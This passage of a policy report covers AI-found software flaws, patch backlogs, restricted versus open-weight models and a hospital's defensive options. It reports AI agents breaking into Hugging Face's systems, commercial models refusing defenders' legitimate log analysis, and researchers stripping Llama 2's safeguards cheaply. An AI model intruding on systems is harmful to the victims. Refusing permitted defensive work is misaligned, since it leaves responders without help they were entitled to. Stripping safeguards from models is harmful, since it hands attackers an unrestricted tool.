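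Organisations can patch flaws faster when they fix their own code. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla likewise had paid engineers who knew the code and could release a new version themselves. FuzzingBrain's results suggest that outsiders can also get flaws fixed when they send fewer reports. Maintainers patched 58% of its findings, which came to only about two per project, but FuzzingBrain may also have given them more time.

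One remedy is to give maintainers a patch along with the report. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits describes a project with OpenAI in which its engineers use AI models to find flaws and help maintainers separate real ones from false alarms. In the first week they submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects. AWS also announced that it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would give $12.5 million to help open-source projects handle reports made with AI.

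After maintainers finish a patch, the hospital still has to install it. Most organisations already fix only a small share of their open vulnerabilities each month, and those with specialised equipment often struggle to test patches before installing them. Some of the contest systems can help with that testing. But if maintainers start producing patches ten times faster and the hospital doesn't install them any faster, its backlog of uninstalled patches will grow.

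### Open weights and restricted access

Developers can give defenders a capable model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can run it, or by offering it only to people they have vetted. Anthropic did the latter with Project Glasswing. The company also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.5-Cyber to Trail of Bits through its Daybreak programme.

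Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start, but it may last only months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, open-weight models would catch up with it between early August and early November 2026.

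Some defenders could use that time well. Mozilla released fixes for its 271 bugs before the end of April. But on 2 November, nearly seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. It had reported many of them only recently, so their maintainers had less than seven months to fix them. Early access is most useful to vetted organisations that own their code, and mostly gives volunteers more flaws to fix.

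The hospital is unlikely to be among the first organisations invited to use a restricted model. It still benefits when Mozilla or the makers of its server program fix their software, as long as it installs the updates. But nobody outside the hospital will use a restricted model to check the hospital's own settings, such as its certificate templates. The same applies to the booking program if the hospital wrote it.

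An open-weight model would help with these problems because the hospital can fix them without waiting for a maintainer. The hospital could have an agent test its network every week and send the results to its administrators. The model would also keep working if its developer changed the rules or withdrew the service. But the hospital would need suitable computers and someone who could tell a real finding from a false one, and small organisations often have neither.

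Attackers would get the same model at the same time as defenders. They could use it to search for flaws that Anthropic has reported but maintainers haven't patched. They don't have Anthropic's list, but different people often find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If attackers can rediscover flaws as easily, a long queue of unpatched flaws becomes more dangerous when open models catch up.

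Safeguards inside an open-weight model offer little protection, because users can remove them. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, cites researchers who removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A company that runs its own model can at least monitor customers and ban them, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but the company's safeguards can also block a defender who is responding to an attack.

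### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse the logs with frontier models from commercial providers. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of command and control. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

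Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the logs never left its systems. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

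The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". A public open-weight model helped the company's defenders, who could not use the leading American models. The case is less helpful as a guide to what a hospital could do, because Hugging Face specialises in AI and had the computers and staff to set up a large model during an emergency.

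Vetting could solve the same problem if it happened in advance. An approved responder might have been able to submit the logs without losing time on an application during the break-in. The data would still leave the hospital, though. The hospital could prepare for both difficulties by sending old attack logs to its usual model during an exercise, and by arranging access to an open-weight model in case the usual one refuses.

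### The US government's position

In 2024 the NTIA could not determine how much open weights added to the risk of cyberattacks. It noted that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and that open models might merely continue this trend. It cited Metasploit as a free tool that was already important in adversary emulation. It also argued that defenders needed lawful access to models with offensive abilities so that they could imitate attackers who used such models.

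The NTIA listed being able to analyse sensitive data without sending it to an outside provider as one of the benefits for companies, and the Hugging Face case supports this. The NTIA's judgment about risk is harder to apply in 2026, because it was writing about models such as Llama 2, long before an AI agent could find hundreds of flaws in a browser.

In July 2026, CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, a guide for federal agencies that use or produce open-source software. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the guide describes open-source software as no more or less risky than other software and treats agencies' ability to inspect the code as an advantage.

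A developer can release an "open source" AI model under an open licence without revealing how it was trained, which leaves agencies unable to tell whether someone tampered with the training data. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* reports that CISA tells agencies to treat such a model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and apply stricter controls.

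The new guide is consistent with Cable and Black's 2024 argument that society could benefit from open dual-use AI tools. They were discussing whether people should be able to publish such tools, while the guide is for agencies deciding whether to run one. An agency that follows the guide can still use an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, but it would have to assess the model and decide how to isolate it beforehand, because responders won't have time during an attack.
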